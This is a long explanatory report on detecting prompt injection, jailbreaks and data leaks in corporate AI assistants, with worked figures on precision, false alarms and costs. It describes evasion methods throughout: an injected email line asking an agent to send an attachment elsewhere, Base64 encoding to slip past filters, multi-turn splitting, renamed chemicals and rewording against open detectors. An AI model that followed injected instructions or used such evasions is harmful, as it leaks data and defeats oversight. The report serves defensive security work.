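Microsoft's detector Presidio returns the type, position and score of each match. In the sentence "I live in 510 Broad st.", Microsoft's example rule identifies "510" as a number, at positions 10 to 13, with a score of 0.5, and software can then replace it. According to Microsoft, Presidio's default minimum score is 0, so an application that keeps the default receives every match, however low its score.

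Each new secret format needs a new rule, which may take someone only minutes to write once they know about the format. Attackers can also disguise a secret whose format is known. An injected instruction could tell the model to encode a key in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, before sending it out, and the encoded key would no longer match the rule. Google Cloud says Model Armor does not decode Base64 or similar encodings, so its other filters could miss the message too.

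### Small trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so nobody has to describe every attack in advance. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes an open model that detects injections and jailbreaks. The model reads up to 512 tokens (word fragments) and labels them "benign" or "malicious". It takes 92 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and a smaller version takes 19.

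A 512-token limit is roughly a page, at Google's estimate of four characters per token. The application has to split a longer prompt and check the pieces in parallel. An instruction that crosses a split may look harmless in both pieces unless the pieces overlap. Semalith v1.4 takes only 11.6 milliseconds but drops anything after about the first 1,000 characters, so if the application doesn't split the text, an attacker could put an instruction further down.

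Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on harmless web text and ordinary prompts, known injections and jailbreaks, artificial injections, and attacks its testers had used against earlier versions. It changed the training to penalise extreme confidence about harmless examples, which made the model less likely to memorise them and improved its results on unfamiliar text. It also changed how the model splits words, because attackers had been inserting spaces to disguise familiar phrases.

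The definition used to label the examples limits what the model can find. Meta counts a text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version had a wider category for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta found it too broad to be useful. The hidden line in the customer's email asks for an attachment and a copy to another address but doesn't tell the model to ignore anything, so even a classifier that applied Meta's definition perfectly might let it through.

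To recognise that line as an attack, a detector would need information showing that the manager had not asked for it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested the most downloaded open injection detectors along with newer ones for agents, and found that only one, Sheltron, could take the user's goal as input. Sheltron's documentation does not mention this use.

To find sensitive data, a classifier can label each token instead of the whole text. OpenAI (2026) released an open model called Privacy Filter that recognises eight categories, including names, account numbers, addresses and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, middle or end of an item, or as a complete item. One more label marks tokens that belong to no category, for a total of 33. A second step chooses the most likely valid sequence of labels, so that, for example,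 an item cannot end before it begins. Users can adjust this step to redact more text and miss less sensitive data, or to redact less and keep more of the context.

Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a laptop and can process 128,000 tokens at once, so long prompts don't need to be split. OpenAI trained it on public and synthetic text, using a model from its GPT-5 family to label public examples that had no labels. Its categories don't reflect a company's definition of confidential data. For instance, it has no salary category, and adding one would require further training.

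### Language models that apply a written policy

A small classifier has to infer the rules that people followed when they labelled its training examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open language models that instead receive a written policy together with the text to judge, and return a verdict with their reasoning.

The example company could write a policy that only payroll and the heads of sales may receive information about individual pay. A judge model could then recognise that "one regional head earns about twice as much as another" breaks the policy, whereas a pattern rule would miss it. The application would have to include the user's identity in the judge's input. If the company later wanted to protect bonuses too, it could add a sentence to the policy without retraining the judge.

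OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the model by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts applying the same policy. OpenAI often launches a new product with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, so a judge seems most useful for new or subtle rules that have few examples.

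A judge is itself a language model, so the text it classifies can mislead it. Cloudflare uses Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose open model, as a judge to recognise a wide range of topics. It gives the example of a prompt that contains a customer's address followed by "this is not PII" (personally identifiable information). That statement may lead the model to classify the prompt as harmless, so Cloudflare also runs Presidio and Prompt Guard 2. If the judge fails to follow its instructions, the system can fall back on the categories of similar earlier prompts. This may not help with the address, because a misled judge still returns a well-formed answer.

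### Probes inside the model

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and transforms the list layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

*p = σ(w · x + b)*

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant and *σ* the function that squeezes the total into that range. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters as a classifier would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

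Only whoever runs a model can add a probe to it, so the example company could add one to a model on its own servers but not to one it reaches through an API. Like other provider filters, the main laboratory probes look for harmful content, such as help with weapons or hacking.

Training a probe to score every token is difficult because the labels usually cover a whole exchange. A conversation that ends in dangerous instructions may begin with a greeting, and the probe shouldn't learn that greetings are dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error in proportion to *e^z*, where *z* is the token's current score before it is converted to a probability. A token scoring 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3, so the harmless beginning has little influence. They also average scores over 16 tokens, because otherwise one odd token could stop a legitimate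 answer.

Long prompts cause a different problem, because averaging a probe's scores over all the tokens can hide a short harmful request. Suppose 20 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt ask for help with an attack and score 5 each, while the others score −1. The average is about −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on this problem. One of its solutions uses the highest token score instead of the average. Another averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, which makes it less sensitive to a single stray token. Google has used these findings in the probes that now protect Gemini.

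The Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano and colleagues built for Reflection AI's Beam model, also keeps a memory of the conversation. Its score can rise during a harmful request, fall if the model refuses, and rise again if the model later starts to help. On their test set, the probe found more harmful passages than a separate language model given the same text. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one extra graphics processor reduced the number of tokens the system could produce by 0.6%.

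### Checks on whole conversations

A user can split a forbidden request into harmless parts. At the example company, someone could ask the assistant which pay band a colleague is in and then ask what that band pays. Both answers might pass a filter that checks each one separately, but together they reveal the colleague's salary. Google Cloud says Model Armor checks each prompt and response separately and keeps no conversation history, so an application that relies on it has to track related requests itself.

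Anthropic's testers used similar tricks against its earlier system, which had one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. Some hid fragments of a question in separate functions of a computer program and asked the model to combine them. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to the output classifier, which had not received the question.

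Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with everything before it. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per thousand attempts. But the new classifier used about 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to check the output as well as the prompt.

### Cascades and their delay

Companies can reduce this cost with a cascade, in which a cheap detector checks everything and passes only doubtful cases to an expensive one. Suppose a classifier takes 5 milliseconds and finds 3% of prompts doubtful, and a judge takes 800 milliseconds. The average delay is:

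*5 + 0.03 × 800 = 29 milliseconds*

The delay is 5 milliseconds for 97% of prompts, which no user would notice, and 805 milliseconds for the other 3%, giving an average of 29. At the example company, the judge would handle 6,000 prompts a day instead of 200,000, or about one every five seconds during working hours.

A cascade misses any attack that its first classifier doesn't pass to the judge. If the classifier passes on 90% of attacks and the judge recognises 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. The classifier therefore usually has a low threshold and produces many false alarms, which the judge then filters out. OpenAI uses this approach for biology and self-harm, where small classifiers pick out text on the topic and Safety Reasoner examines it more closely.

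Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. The system lets through prompts that score below the lower threshold, immediately flags those above the upper one, and sends only the rest to a language model. In their tests, sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic's production system, which it built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, combines a probe, a conversation check and a cascade. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made by further training of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system then combines the scores:

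*z = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier*

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 combine to give 0.65, so a high probe score can be only partly offset by a slightly negative classifier score. Averaging helps because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes, perhaps because the classifier uses the text and the probe uses the model's internal numbers. On real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the single conversation classifier.

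The training data consists of artificial conversations that Anthropic generates from a "constitution", a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system is good evidence that cascades can work on a very large service.

A fixed cascade also accepts the first detector's confident mistakes. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the detectors separately for each request. A small language model looks up how each detector did on similar past inputs and predicts which ones to trust. Those detectors vote, and if they disagree too much, a judge may decide. One setting controls how much agreement the system requires.

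On 450 test requests, the system's low setting took about 0.2 seconds per request and missed 10.6% of attacks. Its high setting took about 0.9 seconds and missed 6.3%. Sending every request to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, took about 1.5 seconds and missed 11.8%. But even at the high setting, the system flagged 7% of harmless requests, compared with 2% for GPT-4o. That would mean about 14,000 false alarms a day at the example company, so the system would be better suited to checking a small number of risky documents than every prompt.

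### What is normal for a user or an agent

Some leaks contain no suspicious text. For example, an employee about to join a competitor could ask the assistant hundreds of reasonable questions about customers. A behaviour model compares this activity with the employee's past activity, regardless of how the questions are worded.

For example, suppose a user opens an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and today opens 130. The anomaly score is:

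*(130 − 40) / 10 = 9*

The user is nine standard deviations above normal. This would practically never happen by chance if daily file counts followed a bell curve, but they don't. The same person might open 130 files when preparing an annual review. The score is useful for deciding which cases to examine first, but it is not the probability of theft. It is also unstable for people with very regular habits. Someone who averages two files a day with a standard deviation of 0.5 reaches a score of 8 by opening six.

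AI assistants disrupt these baselines. If a user at the example company sends the average 20 prompts a day and each prompt retrieves six items, the assistant opens 120 items on the user's behalf. Together with the usual 40, that makes 160 items, which gives a score of 12 on an ordinary day. The company would need a separate baseline for the assistant, or its launch would set off alarms for much of the staff.

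Behaviour models can look for unusual patterns of activity as well as unusual volume. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested several kinds on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. One flags combinations it has never recorded, such as a service reading a database for the first time. Another learns which events usually follow each other and flags an unlikely next step. A third, an Isolation Forest, flags hours with an unusual overall mix of activity. Until Canale added a separate baseline for each user, database table and hour, the models missed attacks that appeared only as a high volume of reads in one log.

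Any one of these signals may be too weak to justify an alert, so Canale combines them into a risk score for each person or device. Each signal has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which is lower for rules that fire often, and it changes the current risk *r* as follows:

*new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)*

Suppose the manager's account opens the salary file for the first time, a signal with weight 0.45, and then emails a new outside address, with weight 0.5. The risk rises to 0.45 and then to 0.725, above Canale's alert level of 0.7. Accumulated risk halves every six hours, so if the email came six hours later, the total would reach only about 0.61. A patient attacker could therefore avoid an alert by spreading the steps out. The simulation also assumed complete logs from every system, which few companies have.

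Agents leave a more detailed record than people do, because each tool call has a name, inputs and a result. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses this information and the order of the calls to find unusual behaviour. A gateway can collect all of this data, so the method works even when a company has bought an agent and cannot read its prompts.

*BekchiAI* (2026) describes a simpler check that compares the tools an agent planned to use with those it called. If the assistant planned to search files and draft a reply but also sent an email with an attachment, the check would show that sending the email was unplanned. This could catch the hidden line in the customer's email if the agent planned before reading it, but a plan made afterwards might already include the attacker's step.

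### Keeping detectors up to date

Developers of trained detectors often look for new attacks by generating them. In *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) at Palo Alto Networks have a language model rewrite known attack prompts. They send the new versions to a target model and keep those that still produce at least a slightly harmful answer. They can also vary details such as punctuation. They then run the prompts through the detector, add the ones it missed to its training data, retrain it and repeat the process.

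Chen and colleagues found that the missed prompts reduced the original detectors' detection of malicious prompts by about 64%, and that retraining on them improved detection in fewer rounds than the simpler methods they compared. They measured this on attacks held out of the process, but those attacks came from the same original collection, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the detectors would recognise a type of attack that nobody has collected yet.

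Detectors for agents need longer examples. Alfano and colleagues built a program that simulates an attacker over a whole session. It can send messages, alter what a tool returns, and return to an earlier point to try something else. A language model then divides each conversation into passages and labels them separately, leaving doubtful ones unlabelled. Separate labels are needed because a conversation with a harmful goal may consist mostly of refusals. With further data from outside suppliers, this produced more than a million labelled passages.

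A probe also needs retraining when the underlying model changes, because the new model's internal numbers mean something different. A behaviour model can update itself, but an attacker who opens slightly more files each week can gradually shift the baseline. The provider updates a cloud filter. Google's overview of Model Armor doesn't describe the training data or give an update schedule, so customers would benefit from regularly rerunning their own set of test prompts.

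These methods help most against attackers who reuse known techniques. Kramár and colleagues say their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting to the defence. Open detectors make this easier, since anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and reword a malicious email on their own computer until the detector labels it "benign".

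## How accurate are the detectors, and what do their errors cost?

If a detector at the example company caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless prompts, over 99% of its alerts would still be false, because almost all the prompts it read would be harmless.

### One attack in 10,000 prompts

Suppose 20 of the company's 200,000 daily prompts contain an attack. With 95% recall, the detector raises 19 true alerts. It also flags 1% of the other 199,980 prompts, which adds about 2,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is therefore:

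*19 / (19 + 2,000) = 0.9%*

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% leaves 200 false alerts and raises precision to about 9%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only 19 of the 199,980 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of about 0.01%. Better recall would barely improve precision, since a detector that caught all 20 attacks but still flagged 1% of harmless prompts would have a precision of about 1%.

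In general, if *b* is the share of prompts that are attacks (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate:

*precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)*

The 20 attacks a day are an invented figure, and a real company would struggle to find its own. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on testing defences against deception, recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible base rates. With 95% recall, the example company would get:

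| False positive rate | 2 attacks a day | 20 attacks a day | 200 attacks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 49% | 90% |

According to the same paper, checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate of attacks. Suppose 2,000 of the daily prompts lead to an email to an outside address, and 10 of the 20 attacks are among them. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate that checked only those emails would raise about 10 true alerts and 20 false ones, so about a third of the alerts would be real. It would miss the other 10 attacks, which is reasonable only if they can do little harm without sending an email.

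Researchers often summarise a detector's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless example. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't change when attacks become rarer, so it is useful for comparing detectors but is little help in predicting how many alerts will be real.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable-looking AUROC of 0.879. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of hijacked agent runs, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were hijacked. If only 0.1% were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%, or about 250 false alerts for every true one.

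Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, did a similar calculation for a prompt injection detector they trained from DeBERTa, a small language model. Its precision was 89% when one prompt in ten was an attack and 7% when one in 1,000 was. If one in 10,000 were an attack, as at the example company, the same error rates would give a precision of under 1%. The invented detector above is therefore about as good as a real one is on ordinary test data.

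### The best detector changes with the test

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several kinds of detector on the same 694 prompts and tested them on four datasets, one similar to the training data and three from different sources. They also tested the injection scanner from LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf toolkit, without retraining it.

No detector was best on every test. DeBERTa had the highest F1 score on harmful-content requests from new sources. A much simpler classifier, which weighs individual words and pairs of words, did best when the harmless prompts contained suspicious language. On a standard injection test, the best detector combined a semantic model with handwritten rules.

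The differences are larger when one fixes the false positive rate and counts the attacks caught. At 5%, DeBERTa and LLM Guard compare as follows:

| Test data | Caught by DeBERTa | Caught by LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to DeBERTa's training data | 94% | 27% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 52% | 21% |
| Injections and harmless prompts that resemble them | 60% | 0.3% |
| Standard injection test | 29% | 33% |

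A 5% false positive rate would mean 10,000 wrongly flagged prompts a day at the example company. At a 1% false positive rate, LLM Guard caught none of the attacks in the third test and DeBERTa caught 35%, though its results varied widely between training runs. On the standard test, DeBERTa caught only 10%.

These results do not rank the two detectors fairly. LLM Guard's scanner is designed to detect injections, which partly explains its weak result on harmful requests. DeBERTa was trained on far fewer examples than a commercial developer would use. But the third test does measure injection detection, and LLM Guard fails it almost completely. A company that had tested it only on standard injections would have had little warning of this failure.

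### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Shire and Kim tested their detectors on 872 harmless prompts about security, instructions or model behaviour from public datasets, and on 600 more that people had written to resemble attacks. Their best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data, but it flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the others. A simpler detector gave a score of 0.72 to a request to explain why it is risky to tell a legal research tool to disregard its system prompt.

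Raising the threshold did not solve the problem, because the detector gave many of these harmless prompts high scores. In one training run, 32% of them scored 0.9 or more. Shire and Kim found that the false positive rate on the public prompts averaged at least 23% at every threshold that kept the F1 score at 0.95 or above.

Adding 419 harmless prompts with security language to the training data cut false alarms on the written prompts from 48% to 0.1%, but false alarms on the public prompts fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. The detector had apparently learned to recognise the style of the new examples. A developer who tested only on prompts written in-house would have concluded that the false alarms were almost gone.

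Ready-made detectors had similar trouble:

| Detector | Injections caught | Harmless security prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 86% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 80% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 42% | 18% |

LLM Guard uses the ProtectAI model. Some of Prompt Guard 2's misses are probably due to Meta's narrow definition of an injection. Llama Guard was built for a different task.

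Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke errors, so an ordinary office should expect much lower rates. But the errors would be concentrated among a few people. If the example company's security team has 50 members who together send 1,000 prompts a day, all resembling the public test prompts, the detector would flag about 310 of them, or six per person. That is 0.16% of the company's prompts, so the overall false positive rate could look acceptable even if the tool were nearly useless to the security team.

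Software developers face the same risk. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, compared the guardrails (runtime filters) on major AI platforms and found that they often wrongly flagged requests to review code as attacks. Filters on outputs raised fewer false alarms, which Unit 42 largely attributed to the models' own safety training. The filters also missed some attacks that used role play.

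### Judging the answer along with the question

A detector that reads only the prompt has to predict how the model will respond. In *SoK*, a systematic study of defences against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of having the detector read the answer too. They tested nine guardrails against nine kinds of attack, with the open model Llama 3 8B as one of the protected models. They also tested 805 ordinary prompts and 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic.

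WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged more than 10% of the toxic-sounding prompts when it judged them alone, but fewer than 5% when it judged the prompt and answer together. Judging both protected the model almost as well. An average of 23.7% of attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B with no guardrail, 14.3% when WildGuard checked only the prompt, and 15.8% when it checked both.

The likely reason is that the answer removes much of the ambiguity. A question about poisons could come from a novelist or a murderer, but an answer that explains how detectives recognise poisoning is harmless either way. The same would apply to leaks. At the example company, "How are the regional heads doing?" is an ordinary question, and the answer leaks data only if it includes their salaries.

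The disadvantage is that checking outputs adds delay, as it usually does. For an agent, the check must also happen before the tool call, because checking an email after the assistant has sent it can't prevent a leak.

GuardReasoner, the best guardrail in the study, reduced the average attack success rate to 13.5%, which was still more than half the rate without it. Wang and colleagues also tested 203 prompt injections on the guardrails that use language models. The injections did not make these guardrails abandon their task, but the guardrails detected only a modest share of them.

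### Unfamiliar attacks and the value of updating

Detectors do worst on attacks that differ from their training examples. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) rewrote each of 100 unsafe prompts in three known jailbreak styles. Llama Guard 8B caught 72% of the originals but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the rewritten versions, even though each version asked for the same thing.

Some of the researchers work at Transurban, a toll-road operator that had built a customer assistant and worried that new attacks would appear after launch. The researchers propose a detector that keeps learning. It uses the numbers inside a small language model to measure how far a prompt lies from its training examples. If the distance is large, it treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and trains on it.

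The team tested this on ten types of attack, using up to about 50 prompts per type for training and a separate 50 for testing. AdaptiveGuard typically reached its best result for a type after two updates of one prompt each, although the hardest type needed 38. Llama Guard typically needed four updates with the same method. Learning new attacks did not make AdaptiveGuard noticeably worse at judging ordinary safe and unsafe prompts. Its F1 score on those stayed at about 85%, compared with 80% for the updated Llama Guard 8B.

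This is good evidence that a detector can learn a new attack from a few examples, but weaker evidence for letting it learn unsupervised, because Yang and colleagues updated it only with attacks. Their precision and recall imply that the novelty check also flagged about 3.5% of familiar prompts, which would be some 7,000 prompts a day at the example company. If the detector treated all of these as attacks, it could learn to block prompts that contain a new product name or are written in Danish. Someone would have to review at least a sample of the flagged prompts before the detector learned from them.

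Attacks adapted to a particular detector succeed much more often than those in fixed test sets. One adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested.

### Scores for commercial products

There is less independent evidence about commercial products. The analyst firm KuppingerCole wrote in 2026 that claims of effectiveness are "rarely backed by reproducible testing". F5, a vendor, also acknowledges in *Setting the standard* (2026) that the industry has no broadly accepted, rigorous standards for evaluating whether AI security controls work.

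In early 2026, the test laboratory SecureIQLab ran 19,679 attacks against F5's AI Guardrails product and reported a composite score of 98.36%. F5 calls the assessment independent but also says it engaged the laboratory. Because a filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, a score for handling attacks does not measure how many harmless prompts the product blocks.

F5 also reports that adding AI Guardrails to its other defences raised protection against attacks on AI applications from 19% to 97%. The low starting point fits the argument that older tools miss most of these attacks. The same page gives a figure of 93.4% for avoiding false positives, but this is for F5's web application firewall, which filters ordinary web requests, so it doesn't show how often AI Guardrails produces false positives.

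SecureIQLab has also designed a test that no vendor commissioned. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* defines 32 scenarios covering inputs, outputs and retrieved data. AMTSO (2026), a standards body for security product tests, lists 4 April 2026 as the start of testing and 20 July as the publication date. A common test like this should be more useful than one commissioned by a vendor, provided it reports false positives for each product.

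Many other comparisons come from companies or researchers with their own product. *DeepContext* (2026) compares a new detector with filters from Microsoft, AWS and Google, and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) ranks fifteen models, including the one it introduces. The consultancy Wavestone has less of a stake in any one detector, and its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* counts false positives as part of a filter's effectiveness.

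Results from a self-interested source can still be useful. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports both kinds of error, so readers can see the trade-off between them. On one of its tests, the new model missed 16% of harmful examples and flagged 3% of harmless ones. YuFeng-XGuard, a model more than ten times larger, missed 43% and had a reported false positive rate of 0.00. Because the paper rounds to two decimal places, the actual rate could be anything below 0.5%, which would mean up to 1,000 false alerts a day at the example company.

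### Why good scores often fail to carry over

A test overstates a detector's accuracy if the detector was trained on some of the same examples. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers checked for this and found that at least 27.1% of a Russian injection test overlapped with their training data. The model caught 99.9% of the attacks in that test but only 88% in the English test. Another detector, YuFeng-XGuard, caught about 90% in both. Extra Russian training could explain some of the gap between HiveTraceGuard-Pro's two scores, but the overlap probably contributed. Few vendors publish such a check, and buyers cannot do it without the training data.

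Paraphrases can cause a less obvious overlap between training and test data. If a developer writes five versions of one attack and divides them between the two sets, the detector can pass the test by recognising a reworded attack from its training data. Shire and Kim avoided this by keeping all versions of a prompt in the same set.

A detector also scores better when the harmless examples in its test are easy to classify. The hijacked-agent detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary runs but 39% of harmless runs that were deliberately hard to classify. At the same threshold, a vendor could report a false positive rate of 12% or 39%, depending on which harmless runs it chose.

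Small tests cannot measure the low error rates that matter most. TrueFoundry's *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers* uses 400 examples per task, about half of them harmless. As a rule of thumb, if a detector makes no errors in *n* trials, its true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. A product that flags none of the 200 harmless examples could therefore still have a false-alert rate of 1.5%, or 3,000 false alerts a day at the example company. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless prompts without a single false alert.

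A balanced test also inflates precision, as it did for the document classifiers. If half the prompts were attacks, the example company's detector would have a precision of 99% instead of 0.9%.

Finally, developers who choose the threshold after seeing the test results will get a better score than a customer, who has to choose one before the attacks arrive. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times and chose the best threshold on separate data each time, and it ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, one detector had a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, but it caught only 68% in the test. Akinrele and Gowda chose thresholds from each test's own results, so their figures at fixed false positive rates are also optimistic.

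A company can get a better estimate of the false positive rate by running the detector on its own traffic in report-only mode. Since almost all prompts are harmless, the share that the detector flags is close to its false positive rate, and nobody has to label the prompts. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows which attacks the detector missed. The company would have to plant test attacks, and the result would apply only to attacks like those.

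### What false alarms cost

The consequences of a detector's errors depend mostly on what happens after an alert. If an analyst spends five minutes on each of the 2,000 false alerts, the work takes 167 hours a day, enough to occupy 21 people full time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would take two people, and at 0.01%, less than two hours a day. Rather than hire 21 people, a company would raise the threshold, or its analysts would stop reading the alerts. Either way, it would catch fewer attacks than the detector's published recall suggests.

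A detector with low precision can still be worthwhile if each alert costs little to handle. With 2,000 false alerts for 19 true ones, the company deals with about 105 false alarms for each attack it catches. If each false alarm takes $5 of staff time, catching an attack costs about $530. Spending that much makes sense to stop the theft of a customer database, but not to stop a rude joke. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes the same point about telephone fraud, where a detector that prompts a callback before a large transfer can justify more false alarms than one that blocks routine calls.

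Blocking harmless prompts takes time from other employees rather than from analysts. If 2,000 people each spend three minutes a day rewording a blocked prompt, the company loses 100 hours of work a day. Shire and Kim note that a block at the gateway is also harder to get past than a refusal by the model. A user can sometimes explain the purpose to a model that refuses, but a blocked prompt never reaches the model. Unless the software gives a reason, the user has to guess which words triggered the block.

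Some people will respond to a wrongly blocked prompt by using a personal chatbot. That prompt was harmless, so moving it may do little damage, but a later one may contain a customer's bank details. A strict filter could therefore increase the leaks it was meant to prevent. Suppose 1% of the 2,000 people whose prompts the detector wrongly blocks each day switch permanently. After 50 working days, 1,000 employees, a tenth of the staff, would be using chatbots that the company's detector cannot monitor. The 1% is invented, and a company would need to measure its own figure, for example by checking whether visits to other AI sites rise after blocks.

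Delay is usually a smaller problem. Most of the guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested added no more than half a second. Half a second on each of 200,000 daily prompts comes to 28 hours a day across the company, or ten seconds per person. GuardReasoner, which gave the best protection in that study, was among the slowest at checking prompts and used the most memory. An agent that makes dozens of model calls for one task would multiply the delay.

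Computing costs depend on the detector's size. In the *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* comparison, the new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, typically took 14 milliseconds per check, and YuFeng-XGuard, with 8 billion, took 72. At the example company's average of seven prompts a second, one copy of the smaller model would be busy about a tenth of the time and one copy of the larger about half. The company would need spare capacity for busy periods, and its prompts, which run to several pages, may take longer to check than the test examples. Even so, running detectors of this size would probably cost much less than 2,000 false alerts a day.

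A detector with 95% recall would miss one of the company's 20 daily attacks, or about 250 in a working year. One successful attack might cost the company more than a year of false alarms, but many missed attacks would achieve nothing, so their average cost is a poor basis for setting a threshold. A low threshold makes more sense where an attack could do serious damage, such as before the assistant sends a file outside the company, and a higher one for ordinary questions.

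### Do these controls reduce breaches?

The evaluations described here tested whether a detector labelled an example correctly or, in Wang and colleagues' study, whether an attack made a model produce harmful text. None measured breaches. A correct label prevents a breach only if the attack would otherwise have worked, the software acts in time, and the attacker does not get the data another way. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 76% of the attacks on Llama 3 8B failed without any guardrail. A detector that caught all of those attacks and no others would have 76% recall but would not prevent any harmful text.

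Surveys of breached organisations do not show whether detectors reduce breaches either. IBM found that 97% of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls, but that figure concerns permissions, not detectors, and it means little without the same figure for organisations that had no breach. Companies that buy detectors may also have larger security teams, which could lower their breach rate even if the detectors did nothing. They may notice more breaches too, which would make the detectors look harmful.

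A convincing study would assign the controls to companies at random and count breaches afterwards. If 5% of companies without the controls suffered an AI breach each year and the controls halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 companies in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Vendors could support a study of that size, but few customers would agree to have their protection decided at random.

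A single company could run a smaller experiment on accidental leaks, which are more common. The example company could turn on warnings for half its departments, chosen at random, and only record detections in the rest. If each half normally sends ten prompts a day containing account numbers or passwords, the group without warnings would produce about 200 cases in a month. If the group with warnings had half as many, the difference would be clear. To see whether the leaks had stopped or just moved, the company could also check whether people who received warnings visited personal chatbots more often.

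## What limits the damage when detection fails?

A detector that catches 95% of the example company's 20 daily attacks lets about one a day reach the assistant. Whether that attack does harm depends on what the assistant can read, where it can send data, and what ordinary software checks before an action goes through. A company can set these limits without knowing how an attack will be worded.

### Assuming that the model will be fooled

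David C doubts that prompt injection can ever be completely fixed. He warns that if an attacker fools a model that can use tools, the worst case is the same as giving the attacker those tools directly. At the example company, a stranger could search everything the sales manager can open and email it anywhere. Filters make this less likely but don't change the worst case, so he prefers deterministic safeguards, ordinary software that applies the same rule however an attacker phrases the text. He says that if a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be a bad choice for the task.

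He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A customer cannot search the company's files or send email in the manager's name, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while the customer's email is in the prompt.

But the manager asked the assistant to read the customer's email, look up the contract and send a reply, and the rule would forbid most of that. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) adds that an overly strict defence only replaces one failure with another, because the agent then abandons tasks or makes up answers. An assistant that cannot open the contract might invent a renewal date, and the manager might pass it on to the customer.

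This is a good objection to blanket bans but a weaker one to narrow limits, since nobody loses much if the assistant cannot attach payroll files to outgoing mail.

### Limits on access

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The sales assistant needs to read the manager's mailbox and the customer records, and to send replies. It doesn't need to delete mail or change who can open a folder, so its credentials should not allow either.

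Credentials should also expire quickly. In Dragos's test of AI providers, a thief began using some stolen keys within hours. A ten-minute token would have expired by then. But short lifetimes do little against prompt injection, because the attacker acts through an agent whose token is still valid.

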